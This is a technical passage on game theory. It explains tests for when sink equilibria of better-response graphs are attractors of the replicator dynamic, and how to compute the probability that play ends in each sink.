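Each term is what one player would gain at β by switching alone to their strategy in α. The set H is resilient to aggregate deviations if Φ(β, α) ≤ 0 for every β in H and every α outside it. If a sink is resilient, its span is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. If Φ(β, α) < 0 for all such pairs, the result extends to similar rules that never reduce a positive probability to zero.

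The test works because, under the replicator dynamic, the probability x(α) of a pure profile α changes at the rate

x(α) · Σ_β x(β)Φ(β, α), summed over all pure profiles β.

Near the span of H, almost all the probability is on profiles in H. If H is resilient, these profiles make no positive contribution to the growth of a profile outside H. Abbadi and colleagues show that, if H is a sink, the negative contributions from profiles in H outweigh any growth due to the small probability outside H.

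The game above fails the test at Front–Left–Top. When α is Back–Left–Bottom, player 1 would lose 1 by switching to Back, player 2 already plays Left, and player 3 would gain 10 by switching to Bottom, so the total is 9. Reducing the payoff of 10 to 1 makes this total 0, and none of the other six totals is positive. The sink is then resilient and its span is an attractor, although the arcs have not changed. We therefore cannot tell from the graph alone whether learning stays near this sink.

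Testing a set requires calculating each player's gain for every pairing of a profile inside the set with one outside it. For a three-player game with 1,000 profiles and a sink of 100, this takes 270,000 calculations.

Resilience is also not necessary for an attractor. In a two-player example from Abbadi and colleagues, a product-set sink consists of all profiles in which both players choose A or B. The span of such a sink is always an attractor, but this sink fails the resilience test. At AA, Row would lose 3 by switching to C and Column would gain 5 by switching to B, so the total for CB is a gain of 2.

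For a two-player sink, resilience is a stricter payoff test than pseudoconvexity because it covers every pair of profiles inside and outside the sink, while pseudoconvexity covers only cavities. A product set has no cavities, so it automatically passes the pseudoconvexity test.

### From a payoff table to a prediction

Together, these results give a procedure for a game small enough to write out:

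1. Find the sinks of the better-response graph, with each tie as two arcs.
2. If the only sink is the whole game, the only attractor is the entire space, so the sinks give no further prediction.
3. Check whether each sink is a single profile, a product set or a single cycle. If it is, its span is an attractor.
4. For any other sink, use the payoffs. In a two-player game, test for pseudoconvexity. With more players, test for resilience.
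5. If the test fails, look for a local source, starting with two-by-two subgames. If there is one, the attractor extends beyond the sink's span and may include another sink.

| Property of the sink | Number of players | What it implies under the replicator dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Single profile | Any | The profile is an attractor |
| Product set | Any | The span is an attractor |
| Single cycle | Any | The span is an attractor |
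| Pseudoconvex | Two | The span is an attractor |
| Resilient to aggregate deviations | Any | The span is an attractor |
| Contains a local source | Any | The span is not an attractor |

A sink may fail every sufficient condition and still have no obvious local source. Biggar and Papadimitriou warn that finding local sources can be very hard, and their proof for pseudoconvex sinks does not show where to look. In that case, simulations that start near the span may reveal an escape route, but they cannot prove that none exists.

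### The chance of ending in each sink

If a game has several sinks, a prediction also needs the probability of reaching each one. Hakim and colleagues calculate these probabilities for play that starts at a pure profile, using a random walk in which the probability of each profitable move is proportional to the mover's gain. They chose these move probabilities to match the replicator dynamic with a little random noise, which leaves the neighbourhood of a pure profile along each arc with roughly the probability that the walk gives that arc.

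Let h(s) be the probability that a walk from profile s ends in a particular sink. It is 1 at profiles in that sink and 0 at profiles in any other sink. Everywhere else,

h(s) = Σₜ P(s, t) h(t),

where P(s, t) is the probability of moving from s to t. Solving these equations gives the probability for every starting profile.

The three-by-three game from Yongacoglu and colleagues has two sinks. One is the equilibrium Top–Left, and the other consists of the four profiles in the lower right corner. From Top–Centre, Column can gain 9 by moving to Left, while Row can gain 2 or 1 by moving into the corner. The walk therefore goes to Top–Left with probability 9/12, or ¾. The probability is the same from the other three profiles outside the sinks. If all nine profiles are equally likely starting points, the walk ends at Top–Left with probability 1/9 + 4/9 × ¾ = 4/9.

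If a randomly picked player makes a best response instead, the chance from each outside profile falls to ½ and the overall chance falls to ⅓. The sinks stay the same, but the forecast depends on how fast players respond to large gains.

Hakim and colleagues treat ties separately, giving each tied move a probability proportional to a number ε and letting ε approach zero. A tied move then matters only when the walk has reached a group of profiles with no other way out, which they call a pseudosink. One of their examples is a non-strict pure equilibrium that lies outside every sink.

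Because tied moves are rare, the walk reaches its long-run visit frequencies inside a pseudosink before it leaves. If all the tied moves out are equally likely when available, the chance of leaving by a particular move is proportional to how often the walk visits the profile where that move starts. The algorithm replaces each pseudosink with a single point that has these exit probabilities. It repeats this until no pseudosinks remain, then drops the other tied moves and solves the equations. For a graph with E arcs, the running time is at most proportional to E^(4/3).

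These equations do not cover mixed starting points. For those, Hakim and colleagues rely on the simulations described in the section on large games, which start from randomly drawn mixed profiles.

The calculation for pure starting points also assumes that play never leaves a sink. In the three-player counterexample, it gives a walk from 000 zero probability of reaching 111, although the replicator dynamic with small disturbances can get there. Its probabilities therefore predict long-run behavior more reliably when the sinks have passed one of the tests for attractors.
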